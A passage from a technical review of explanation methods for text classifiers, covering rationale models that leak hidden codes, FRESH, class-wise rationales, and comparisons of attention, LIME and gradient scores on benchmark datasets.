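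A chance imbalance in the generator's selections can start this process. Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain "service", so the word is unrelated to the label. Early in training, the generator happens to select only "service" in 60 of the negative reviews and 40 of the positive ones. The predictor minimises its squared error on these selections by outputting 0.4, the share of positive reviews among them. Selecting "service" now gives an error of 0.16 in a negative review and 0.36 in a positive one, so training pushes the generator to select it more often in negative reviews and less often in positive ones. This lowers the predictor's output further.

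Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this kind of failure degeneration. In their simplest example, the generator selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The rationale is short and sufficient for a perfect prediction, but it explains nothing. This works only if the predictor can tell where each selected word was in the text, as it can in versions of the model that replace unselected word vectors with zeros and leave the others in place, such as Liu and colleagues' version.

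Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that joint training can favour such codes. If the input fully determines the category and there are at least as many input features as categories, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The generator classifies the input and passes the result to the predictor through the position of the selected feature. On images of handwritten digits, a jointly trained model was 96 per cent accurate when the predictor received a single pixel. One pixel cannot show what a digit looks like, so the information must have come from the choice of pixel. However, the theorem describes the best possible solution, which training on text may not reach.

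The evidence from text models is weaker. Yu and colleagues trained Lei et al.'s model on sentences about the appearance of beers, with a strict limit on rationale length. It tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Because most of these reviews begin with the colour, Yu and colleagues suspect that the generator used some colours to stand for positive and others for negative. The model was 76.4 per cent accurate, compared with 82.3 per cent for a classifier given the full text. But drinkers may prefer some colours, in which case these words are real evidence.

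Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes more systematically. They trained a separate network to predict the model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. For the 2016 model, this network was right 69.1 per cent of the time on IMDB and 59.7 per cent on SST, where guessing would give 50. On Evidence Inference, a dataset about medical trials, it did no better than guessing. As they point out, a mask can contain information about the decision without the predictor using it. A mask also reveals the length of the text, and unhappy reviewers may tend to put their verdict in a different place than happy ones.

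A code can also look like an ordinary rationale. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which an ordinary classifier first processes the whole review. If it predicts "positive", the generator selects the three most positive words, and if it predicts "negative", the three most negative. The predictor then classifies the review from those three words. Every rationale would look sensible, but the first classifier makes the decision, and nobody can see how it does so. A single neural generator could learn to do both the classification and the selection, and readers could not rule this out by looking at its rationales.

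### Checking the words left over

If the generator passes on a code, the real evidence usually remains among the unselected words. Yu and colleagues therefore add a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from those words. They train the generator to make this task hard by adding a penalty to its cost:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (predictor's error − complement predictor's error + margin)

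Suppose the margin in the toy example is 0.2 and errors are squared errors, as before. If the generator selects {service}, the complement predictor receives "not good" and has an error of 0.01. The penalty is 0 − 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.19, which raises the loss from 0.07 to 0.26. If the generator selects {not, good}, the complement predictor receives "service", outputs 0.5 and has an error of 0.25. The penalty is 0, so the loss stays at 0.13 and {not, good} again has the lower loss.

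Yu and colleagues also tried an introspective generator, which classifies the full text and uses the predicted label to choose the words. This makes a code easier to learn, because the generator starts with the answer. They tested both changes on single-aspect beer reviews, where a classifier given the full text was 87.1 per cent accurate:

| Model | Accuracy from the rationale (%) | Accuracy from the unselected words (%) |
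|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| 2016 model | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| 2016 model with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective generator | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective generator with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The introspective generator shows why accuracy is a poor test of a rationale. Its rationales give almost the same accuracy as the full text, but the words it leaves out contain more evidence than those left out by a random selection. Adding the complement predictor largely corrects this problem but lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. The complement predictor changes the 2016 model much less, and even with the best model, the words left out are enough to classify nearly three quarters of the reviews correctly.

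The results with people were similar. Two evaluators guessed the sentiment of reviews with the rationale blanked out. They were right 63.5 per cent of the time for the 2016 model and 58.0 per cent for the introspective generator with the complement predictor. A score of 50 per cent would mean that nothing useful was left in the remaining text.

Zheng and colleagues object that this method does not rule out codes. The penalty ensures that the rationale contains the evidence, but not that the predictor uses it. A generator can select all the real evidence and add the first word or the first two words of the text as a signal. The complement predictor then has no evidence left, and the predictor can ignore the evidence and use only the signal. Including the evidence would even make the rationale look more convincing.

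### Teaching the predictor before the generator

Jethani and colleagues instead change how the predictor is trained. Their method, REAL-X, first trains the predictor on randomly selected features, which cannot contain a code, then trains the generator while the predictor stays fixed. In the toy example, the predictor would see "service" alone equally often from positive and negative reviews and learn to output 0.5, so selecting {service} would again give an objective value of 0.32. They also use EVAL-X, a predictor trained in the same way, to test other methods. If a model is accurate with its own predictor but EVAL-X cannot predict the label from the same selections, the model has probably learned a code.

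The drawback is that the predictor must handle every possible selection, and the number of selections doubles with each additional word. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) returns to joint training for this reason. It mixes each feature with a value drawn at random from the data, in proportions that the generator sets. A predictor can easily use a zero as a signal, but a randomly drawn value looks much like a real one.

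Ellinson and colleagues focus particularly on features that determine which other features matter. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of hot chocolate in cold weather and of iced drinks in warm weather. A jointly trained model can leave the temperature out of the rationale on every warm day, because the predictor can use its absence as a signal that the day was warm. The rationale then omits the temperature even though it matters every day. Ellinson and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often such omissions can occur and report that real models often come close to it.

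None of their experiments uses text, where the method may protect less well. They acknowledge that a predictor could still detect the replacements if it learned which features occur together. Learning this would be difficult for many kinds of data, but a pretrained language model has already learned which words fit together, so it might detect a random word in the middle of a sentence.

### FRESH: separate models for scoring and predicting

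Jain and colleagues also end joint training, in a method called FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding). It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it to score every word. The scores can come from attention, gradients, LIME or any other method.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the words with the highest scores or the unbroken passage with the highest total.
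3. Train a new classifier on these snippets and the original labels. It makes the final predictions and never sees a full text.

Given the toy review's attention weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 and a limit of two words, FRESH would keep "not good". The scores do not need to explain the scoring classifier's decisions faithfully to be useful for picking words, because the guarantee applies to the new classifier.

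Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the 2016 model and the differentiable mask of Bastings and colleagues, using BERT or a similar transformer in every model. The table gives average F1 scores over several training runs for the best version of each method:

| Dataset | Share of text kept (%) | Full text | 2016 model | Differentiable mask | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
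| AG News | 20 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 10 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movies | 30 | 0.95 | 0.87 | not given | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH did better than the 2016 model on four of the five datasets and nearly matched the full-text model on two. It was also more stable. With attention as the scoring method, its F1 on SST ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82. With gradients, however, its best F1 on SST was 0.70, below the 2016 model's average.

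In the human evaluation, three annotators classified each of 100 texts from the rationale alone. With FRESH's unbroken passages, they identified the sentiment of 92 per cent of film reviews, four points more than with the 2016 model's. On MultiRC, where the task is to judge answers to questions, they were right 69 per cent of the time, 12 points more than with the 2016 model's passages but only four more than with random ones. A difference of four texts in 100 is weak evidence that FRESH finds the right passage. The advantage over random selection was clearer for scattered words from film reviews, where annotators were right 87 per cent of the time with FRESH's words and 65 per cent with random ones.

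When the final classifier is trained separately, it can't influence the selections, which removes the feedback that makes a code grow. But the classifier still learns from selections made by a model that was trained on the labels. Jethani and colleagues warn that a classifier retrained on selected features can learn any code they contain. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test on IMDB, masks from FRESH predicted the decision 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for the 2016 model. On Evidence Inference, FRESH's masks predicted it 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

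Other researchers have kept joint training and tried to make it easier. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, train a small model both on the labels and to imitate a larger model's selections and predictions. This improved the accuracy of small BERT models on IMDB. Dai and Goebel regard the design as faithful because it replaces unselected words with zeros. However, if the larger model has learned a code, the small one will copy it.

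### Why the generator chose those words

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH offers no ready explanation of why it selected a particular rationale or how the final classifier uses it. Explaining why FRESH labelled a review negative means explaining both why one network selected "not good" and why another labelled those words negative. The rationale makes the second easier to explain by reducing the input to a few words, but it does not explain the first.

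Zheng and colleagues tested how predictable the choice of words is. They trained the 2016 model and the differentiable mask on SST with five categories, then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 of the replacements and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment and that the original rationale was still adequate in all 91.

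When the prediction stayed the same, the selection still changed after 23 per cent of the word replacements with the 2016 model and 34 per cent with the differentiable mask. With the differentiable mask, more than 70 per cent of the changes affected a word other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. Graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of a model's selections and tried to match further selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would give.

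The rationales in this experiment are still accurate records of what the predictor received, but the changes show that a user can't learn how the generator works from a few examples. Someone who sees "not good" selected in one review has little basis for predicting what the model will select in the next. The changes don't show that the models used a code, since a sentence may contain several equally good sets of words.

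### Separate evidence for each label

A single rationale also hides that a text may contain evidence on both sides. For example, a review can praise a beer's foam and complain that it tastes like water. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) train a model to find a rationale for each label, regardless of which label is correct.

For the label "positive", one generator selects words from positive reviews and another selects words from negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, receives only the selected words and estimates whether they came from a positive review. Training rewards both generators when the discriminator classifies their words as coming from a positive review, and rewards the discriminator for classifying correctly. Another set of networks does the same for "negative".

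This arrangement discourages codes. If the generator for positive reviews selects commas, the generator for negative reviews can select them too, so commas don't help the discriminator tell the reviews apart. If "delicious" occurs in 30 per cent of positive reviews but only 5 per cent of negative ones, the generator for negative reviews can select it in at most 5 per cent of them. If there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and both generators select the word whenever they can, 30 out of every 35 reviews in which it is selected are positive. The generator for positive reviews therefore does best by selecting words that are common in positive reviews and rare in negative ones.

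Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case where words occur independently of one another within each category. The proof does not cover phrases like "not good", whose meaning depends on the combination of words. From "service not good", a generator that selects positive evidence could pick "good" and leave out "not". In their human evaluation, Chang and colleagues warned participants that some rationales might mislead them by hiding negations.

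One test used Amazon reviews that list pros and cons, and measured how much the selected words overlapped with the correct side of the list. Class-wise rationales for the true label had an F1 score of 43.6 for books and 46.4 for electronics, against 29.5 and 31.3 for Lei et al.'s model. The class-wise method also had the highest score on five of six aspects of beer and hotel reviews. On the smell of beers, it scored 40.1 against 57.3 for Lei et al.'s model, perhaps because the annotated passages often contain mixed opinions.

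People shown only the selected words guessed the intended label more often with this method than with the alternatives in almost every test, including tests of rationales for the wrong label. This is good evidence that the method finds words people associate with each label. It is weaker evidence of why a classifier made its prediction, because the method produces a rationale for "positive" even when the review is clearly negative.

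### Evidence that is only correlated with the label

A rationale can also be sufficient because of an accident in the data, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages. Unlike a code, this rationale shows the predictor's real reason, so it can help someone find faults in the classifier. It is misleading only if the user takes it as a reason why the message is about atheism.

Most research on rationales since 2016 treats such a selection as a mistake. Liu and colleagues say the framework aims to explain the connection between a text and its label, rather than the output of a particular model. This aim differs from LIME's and explains why these papers judge rationales by their overlap with human annotations.

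The usual training objective does not distinguish real evidence from accidental evidence, because it rewards selecting whatever words reveal the most about the label. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) proposes judging words by what happens when they are removed. Removing the real evidence changes what the remaining text implies about the label, but removing an accidental clue does not, as long as the real evidence is still there. Training on this basis treats "Posting" like any irrelevant word, and it improved overlap with human annotations by up to 10.4 per cent over competing methods. The approach assumes that the real evidence is enough to determine the label. If a message is ambiguous without its header, removing "Posting" changes what a reader could infer.

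Liu et al. (2025) argue that the generator can create false correlations even when the data contain none. They trained a generator to select 10 per cent of each beer review without regard to the label, then trained a predictor on these selections. The predictor reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58 per cent accurate on the same selections, which suggests that they contained little evidence about the rating.

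Two problems make this experiment less conclusive. A large network can memorise training examples from a few odd words, and the predictor did much worse on new reviews. The classifier trained on full reviews had never been given such fragments, so its score of 58 per cent may understate how much evidence they contained.

Their remedy provides more direct evidence. They add an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that "service" alone means negative, the attacker can select "service" from a positive review and get a negative prediction. They then train the predictor to give each label a probability of 0.5 for the attacker's selections. The attacks succeeded very often without this training and about half the time with it, as expected if the predictor was guessing.

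The attacker could also select real evidence, such as a compliment in an otherwise negative review. Liu and colleagues show that this should not ruin the predictor. If the compliment is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor is trained on it with the label 1 (positive) at least as often as with the label 0.5. In the worst case, it learns the average of the two labels, 0.75, which is still a positive prediction.

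The table gives F1 scores for overlap with human annotations when the model selects about 10 per cent of the text:

| Reviews and aspect | 2016 model | 2016 model with attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer, smell | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

The scores also improved on the beer reviews when the model selected 20 or 30 per cent of the text. But every text result comes from a single random seed, and Guerreiro and Martins found that similar models can vary greatly between seeds, so the consistency of the improvement is more convincing than the size of any one gain.

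*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, deals with the evidence that training leaves out when one remark is enough for the prediction. It replaces the usual objective for the generator with the length of the vector that the network computes from the selected words. Networks tend to produce long vectors for inputs they have learned to use and short ones for noise, so the generator can still be rewarded for selecting a second useful remark. On four text datasets, the method found better rationales than several versions of the usual objective. But a long vector shows only that the network can use the words, not necessarily that they determined the prediction.

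### What people take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly object that people infer more from a highlight than the design guarantees. Some will take it as a summary of the important parts, which the model selected first and then used to make its prediction. Others will take it as supporting evidence for a prediction the model had already made. Training rewards accurate predictions and short, unbroken selections, which doesn't ensure that either interpretation is correct.

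They illustrate the danger with an invented review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only by its length. Suppose "Iran" is more closely associated with negative reviews in the data than "disappointed" is. The generator has learned to imitate rationales written by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore infers "negative" from "Iran" but selects "disappointed", and the predictor labels the review negative.

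Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but a user would conclude that the model had made an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed". The rationale is plausible, and it satisfies the usual guarantee because the predictor did use "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that training models to give more convincing rationales does not solve the problem and can make the deception worse.

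They propose changing the order to predict, select and verify. A classifier first makes its prediction from the full text. A selector then chooses some of the words, and the classifier must make the same prediction from those words alone. In the toy review, {not, good} passes because the classifier still gives "negative" a probability of 0.9, while {good} fails because it leads to "positive". The selector cannot use its choice of words to signal a hidden decision to the classifier, since the prediction is already final, and accuracy does not suffer.

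Passing this check supports the claim that the highlighted words are sufficient for the prediction, but not the claim that the classifier relied on them alone. In the film review, "disappointed" might pass even if the classifier had based its prediction on "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the highlight does not include all the evidence and present it only as support for the decision.

Zheng and colleagues think instead that the selection should come before the prediction, with a generator that gathers all the relevant evidence impartially and a predictor that weighs it. They also object that Jacovi and Goldberg choose words by running the classifier on sentences with words masked out, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this risk by including randomly highlighted texts in the classifier's training. Zheng and colleagues' alternative would need a generator whose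 choices people can understand, but their own experiments suggest that current generators do not meet that condition.

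## The three approaches tested on the same tasks

Attention and LIME can both score the words behind the same prediction by the same network, so researchers can compare them directly. A select-then-predict model makes its own prediction, so researchers can test it on the same dataset as the other two approaches but not on the same classifier. None of the main comparisons includes all three approaches.

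### How far the methods agree

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, examined whether different methods select the same words. They trained a linear SVM, XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many decision trees), an LSTM with attention, and BERT. The texts were 12,000 Yelp reviews, the SST sentences, and 1,200 reviews that were either genuine or deceptive. For each classifier, they compared the top words according to LIME, SHAP and the classifier's built-in scores, which are attention weights for the LSTM and BERT and coefficient sizes for the SVM.

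They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten with five words in common have a similarity of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The paper prints the top ten words for one restaurant review, and comparing the built-in list with LIME's gives these results:

| Classifier | Words in both lists | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
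| XGBoost | 9 | 0.82 |
| SVM | 5 | 0.33 |
| LSTM with attention | 5 | 0.33 |
| BERT | 1 | 0.05 |

This is a single review, but the averages follow a similar pattern. Different methods generally agreed least on the LSTM, and the results for BERT were similar. The overlap was nearly always greater than chance. Comparing only the top one or two words did not increase the overlap much, so the methods often disagree even about the most important word.

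LIME tends to make different classifiers look more alike than their built-in scores do. Lai and colleagues think this is because LIME depends only on what a classifier predicts, not on how it works. However, two classifiers that gave a text the same label did not always share more top words than two that disagreed. On the deceptive reviews, classifiers that agreed shared fewer top words, regardless of the method used to find them.

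A low overlap shows that the choice of method affects what a user sees, but it does not show which method is right. Even for the SVM, whose coefficients can be inspected, half of LIME's words in the example differ from the built-in list. Both lists could be accurate, because a coefficient applies to every text, while LIME's score also depends on the word's role in the text being explained.

Jain and Wallace had tested attention by checking whether it agreed with other importance measures. Neely, Schouten and colleagues applied the same test to other methods in *Order in the Court* (2021). They used the same LSTM design and added DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Besides LIME, they tested integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a blank text to the real one, and two ways of estimating Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DistilBERT has attention in every layer,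 so they combined the layers into one score per word. They repeated the comparison with a different LIME set-up in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022).

The table gives average values of Kendall's τ from the 2022 paper, for 500 texts per dataset and three training runs. The last three datasets consist of sentence pairs:

| Dataset | LSTM: attention and LIME | LSTM: LIME and integrated gradients | LSTM: Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | DistilBERT: attention and LIME | DistilBERT: LIME and integrated gradients | DistilBERT: Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP |
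|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| SST | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| MNLI | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

For the LSTM on single texts, the other methods agree with one another much more than attention agrees with LIME. For DistilBERT, hardly any methods agree, except pairs in which one method is built on the other. Rejecting attention in DistilBERT because of low agreement would therefore mean rejecting LIME and SHAP too.

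Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning implies that the LSTM results are also a weak test of attention. In the 2021 paper, replacing the LSTM's attention with uniform weights changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on all five datasets.

The two papers also show that agreement between methods can depend heavily on how LIME is run. In 2021 Neely and colleagues used their own implementation of LIME with 250 perturbed texts, and in 2022 they used a standard library with 1,000. For the LSTM, the τ between LIME and integrated gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.65 on IMDB and fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on SST. The figures for attention and integrated gradients were the same in both papers, so the change must have come from LIME.

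Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank agreement to evaluate attention, partly because nobody has shown that a single ideal ranking exists. A ranking of words may capture only a small part of what a classifier does, so several different rankings could be faithful. In their example of how unimportant words can lower τ, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" in a film review sentence, but the average τ was only 0.01.

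Their argument is convincing as an objection to treating LIME or gradients as the correct answer, but less so as a defence of all the methods, because Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to estimate the same Shapley values. When the τ between these two methods' rankings is 0.04, at least one of them must be ranking the words badly by that standard. They also advise checking explanations against human intuition, alongside other tests, but this check would establish plausibility rather than faithfulness.

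Methods can also disagree because they score different units of text. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports that attention and gradient methods agree fairly well with one another but not with LIME. Transformers split rare words into pieces, so attention and gradient methods often highlight fragments of words, while LIME scores whole words.

### Which word scores do best

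To rank the methods, researchers need a test that does not use another method as the answer. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, measured five properties:

- Agreement with annotators: people's marked words should receive high scores.
- Faithfulness: masking the top-scored words, in steps of 10 per cent, should quickly lower the classifier's performance.
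- Confidence indication: the scores should make it possible to predict how confident the classifier was.
- Consistency across models: if two networks process a text similarly, their explanations should be similar.
- Consistency across texts: if one network processes two texts similarly, their explanations should be similar.

They tested LIME, gradient methods and methods that remove words, but not attention. The classifiers were BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short phrases. The table gives the average of the five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Gradient × input" multiplies each word vector by its gradient and takes the length of the result:

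| Classifier | Task | Random scores | LIME | Shapley sampling | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Sentence pairs | 0.201 | 0.809 | 0.479 | 0.796 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 0.517 | 0.604 | 0.481 | 0.676 |
| BERT | Tweets | 0.185 | 0.553 | 0.667 | 0.754 |
| CNN | Sentence pairs | 0.209 | 0.571 | 0.460 | 0.881 |
| CNN | Film reviews | 0.468 | 0.572 | 0.648 | 0.759 |
| CNN | Tweets | 0.384 | 0.681 | 0.630 | 0.636 |
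| LSTM | Sentence pairs | 0.166 | 0.759 | 0.606 | 0.820 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | 0.343 | 0.233 | 0.605 | 0.685 |
| LSTM | Tweets | 0.225 | 0.630 | 0.526 | 0.693 |

A gradient method came first or second in every row. LIME was the best of the other methods overall and came first in two rows, but it scored below random for the LSTM on film reviews. That LSTM had an F1 score of 0.57, so it had learned little that could be explained.

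LIME and the methods that remove words were better at indicating the classifier's confidence. Atanasova and colleagues had expected this, because these methods derive their scores from changes in that confidence. LIME also did well on consistency across models, especially for BERT.

The averages combine faithfulness with agreement with people, so the method with the highest average may not be the most faithful. They are also hard to interpret in absolute terms, since random scores averaged 0.517 for BERT on film reviews, more than Shapley sampling did. But gradient methods were again the best on faithfulness alone.

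The gradient results depend on how the researchers combined the numbers in each word's vector. For BERT on sentence pairs, gradient × input scored 0.796 when they took the vector's length but 0.364 when they took the mean. A length is never negative, so the higher-scoring version cannot show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. LIME's coefficients can, but the comparison's scores don't reflect this advantage.

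Gradients also take less computation. For BERT, LIME needed about 4 times as many operations as a simple gradient method on sentence pairs, 570 times as many on tweets and 750 times as many on film reviews. Shapley sampling needed more than LIME on sentence pairs and film reviews. But LIME works without access to the classifier's internals.

The strongest recent comparison, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), moves Shapley methods ahead of gradient methods. It reports that SHAP and another Shapley method did well on all its measures and text datasets. Gradient methods came next, and scores based purely on attention were notably weaker. This change may be partly due to Atanasova and colleagues using an approximation that took less computation. The result does not raise LIME's position, because LIME's usual settings do not produce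 Shapley values.

It also gives a reason why attention performed poorly in transformers. Most of the weights describe relations between words and need not indicate what the final output depends on. The exception is the attention at the classification token, a position that the transformer uses to make its prediction. A Shapley method that combines this attention with gradients performed about as well as SHAP. Attention is therefore useful as part of an explanation, as Serrano and Smith had found when they multiplied it by its gradient.

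### Texts from a new domain

A classifier often has to process texts unlike those it was trained on, such as film reviews after training on restaurant reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested post hoc scores and select-then-predict models on such texts. They trained a BERT classifier on each of six review datasets. Their post hoc methods included attention and several gradient methods but not LIME.

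They used Carton and colleagues' correction for what the classifier predicts from an empty text. With sufficiency reversed so that higher is better, the corrected score is

(sufficiency of the rationale − sufficiency of an empty text) ÷ (1 − sufficiency of an empty text)

In the toy review, the classifier assigns "negative" a probability of 0.5 for both an empty text and the rationale {service}, so the corrected score is 0 for {service} and 1 for {not, good}.

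They expected explanations to become less faithful in a new domain, but the scores often rose. These are the corrected sufficiency scores, averaged over several rationale lengths:

| Trained on | Tested on | Random words | Attention | Attention × gradient | Gain of attention × gradient over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
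| Yelp | IMDB | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| SST | SST | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| SST | IMDB | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| SST | Yelp | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

When the Yelp classifier is applied to SST, the score for attention × gradient rises from 0.32 to 0.45. But the score for random words rises more, so the advantage over random falls by more than half. The first increase alone would suggest that the explanations had improved, so Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend comparing every score with a random baseline. By this standard, changing the domain does not always make the explanations worse, since the advantage grows in the other three cases.

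Attention × gradient beat every other method on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, in every combination of training and test data. Attention alone was sometimes no better than choosing words at random. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, attention scored 0.22 on comprehensiveness, while random words scored 0.27.

For the select-then-predict models, they measured how well the predictions held up. They tested the differentiable mask of Bastings and colleagues with an LSTM, and FRESH with BERT. The FRESH results below use attention × gradient to choose the words. All figures are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs:

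| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM, full text | LSTM, differentiable mask | BERT, full text | BERT, FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 81.7 | 77.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| SST | Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Yelp | SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Groceries | Groceries | 67.9 | 66.6 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
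| Groceries | Instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |

In 9 of the 12 moves to a new domain, the differentiable mask did not differ significantly from the LSTM with the full text. FRESH matched its full-text counterpart in five of the 12, using either attention × gradient or one of the other scoring methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models are usable in new domains. That is true of many of the pairs, but five runs are too few to detect moderate differences, and the models trained on Yelp did badly, with FRESH scoring 27.5 points lower on SST than with the full text. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that the differentiable mask learned too many Yelp-specific patterns from the very large Yelp training set, and the same may apply to FRESH.

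The amount of text that the differentiable mask selects also depends on its training data. On the same SST sentences, the model trained on SST kept 56.8 per cent of the words, while the model trained on Yelp kept 14.1 per cent. The length of a rationale is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a text contains.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also asked whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness predict which scoring method will work best in FRESH. They found a significant correlation in only four cases across 18 combinations of training and test data. Each correlation compares only a handful of methods, so the tests could easily miss a real relationship. There is also no strong reason to expect one, because the two scores describe how an existing classifier reacts to a shortened text, whereas FRESH trains a new classifier that can learn to use such texts.

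### Why human rationales can score badly

Many comparisons use the words that people marked, called human rationales, as the correct answer. If classifiers also rely on these words, the words should get high sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets with logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa, and found that human rationales often score badly.

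Sometimes the annotator is at fault. In a fact-checking example, the claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotator marked the evidence about the date but left out the album's title. The rationale scores only 0.005 for sufficiency, where 1 is best, because the marked text doesn't show which release the date refers to.

In other cases the rationale is reasonable and the classifier is at fault. One sentence pair describes a man sitting on a couch and then claims he is lying down. A person needs little more than the two verbs to see the contradiction, but the classifier had not learned that they conflict. The human rationale scores 0.002 for sufficiency but 0.999 for comprehensiveness. A faithful explanation of this classifier would have to include words a person would consider unnecessary.

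The two standards do not agree more closely when the classifier is more accurate. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. The rationales' comprehensiveness was higher with strong models, but only 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa. Comparing sufficiency scores across classifiers can therefore make the more accurate classifier's explanations look worse.

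Carton and colleagues also removed words from the human rationales at random and tracked sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If sufficiency falls slowly, the rationale contains words that are either irrelevant or redundant. If the removed words are redundant, comprehensiveness falls quickly, because they are evidence in their own right and the classifier can use them again once they are outside the rationale. It falls slowly if they are irrelevant.

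The rationales for film reviews, SST sentences and personal attacks were redundant. This supports Serrano and Smith's suggestion that repeated evidence keeps a prediction unchanged when one sentence is erased. In tasks that compare a claim or question with a text, the rationale's words depended more on one another, and sufficiency fell quickly. A method that scores words one at a time is likely to work less well on these tasks.

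These results explain why rankings by plausibility and by faithfulness can differ. Atanasova and colleagues also found that models whose explanations scored well on faithfulness did not necessarily score well on agreement with people. The plausibility ranking also changes with the data. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, attention agreed best with annotators on HateXplain, with an F1 score of 0.60 for individual words. On posts that mix Hindi and English, LIME agreed best, with 0.45, when each method kept only its top-scored words. The paper is about aligning models with human rationales during training, so its results may not apply to ordinary classifiers.

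### What people can do with the explanations

The best method also depends on what the user is trying to do. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, gave people three tasks involving CNNs that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative and scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics.

1. Participants saw explanations from two classifiers and chose the more reasonable one. One classifier was deliberately worse.
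2. Participants saw only the top three words or phrases for a confident prediction and guessed the category. A guess counted as correct if it matched the classifier's prediction, even when the classifier was wrong.
3. Participants saw the evidence for and against an uncertain prediction, along with its probability, and guessed the true category.

A confident correct answer scored 1, an unsure one scored 0.5, and wrong answers scored the same amounts below zero. Each method explained 100 texts per task and dataset, half of which the classifier had got wrong. The table gives average scores for LIME, random words and three other methods. Relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network to the words, Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to score phrases, and the decision trees imitate the network's final layers:

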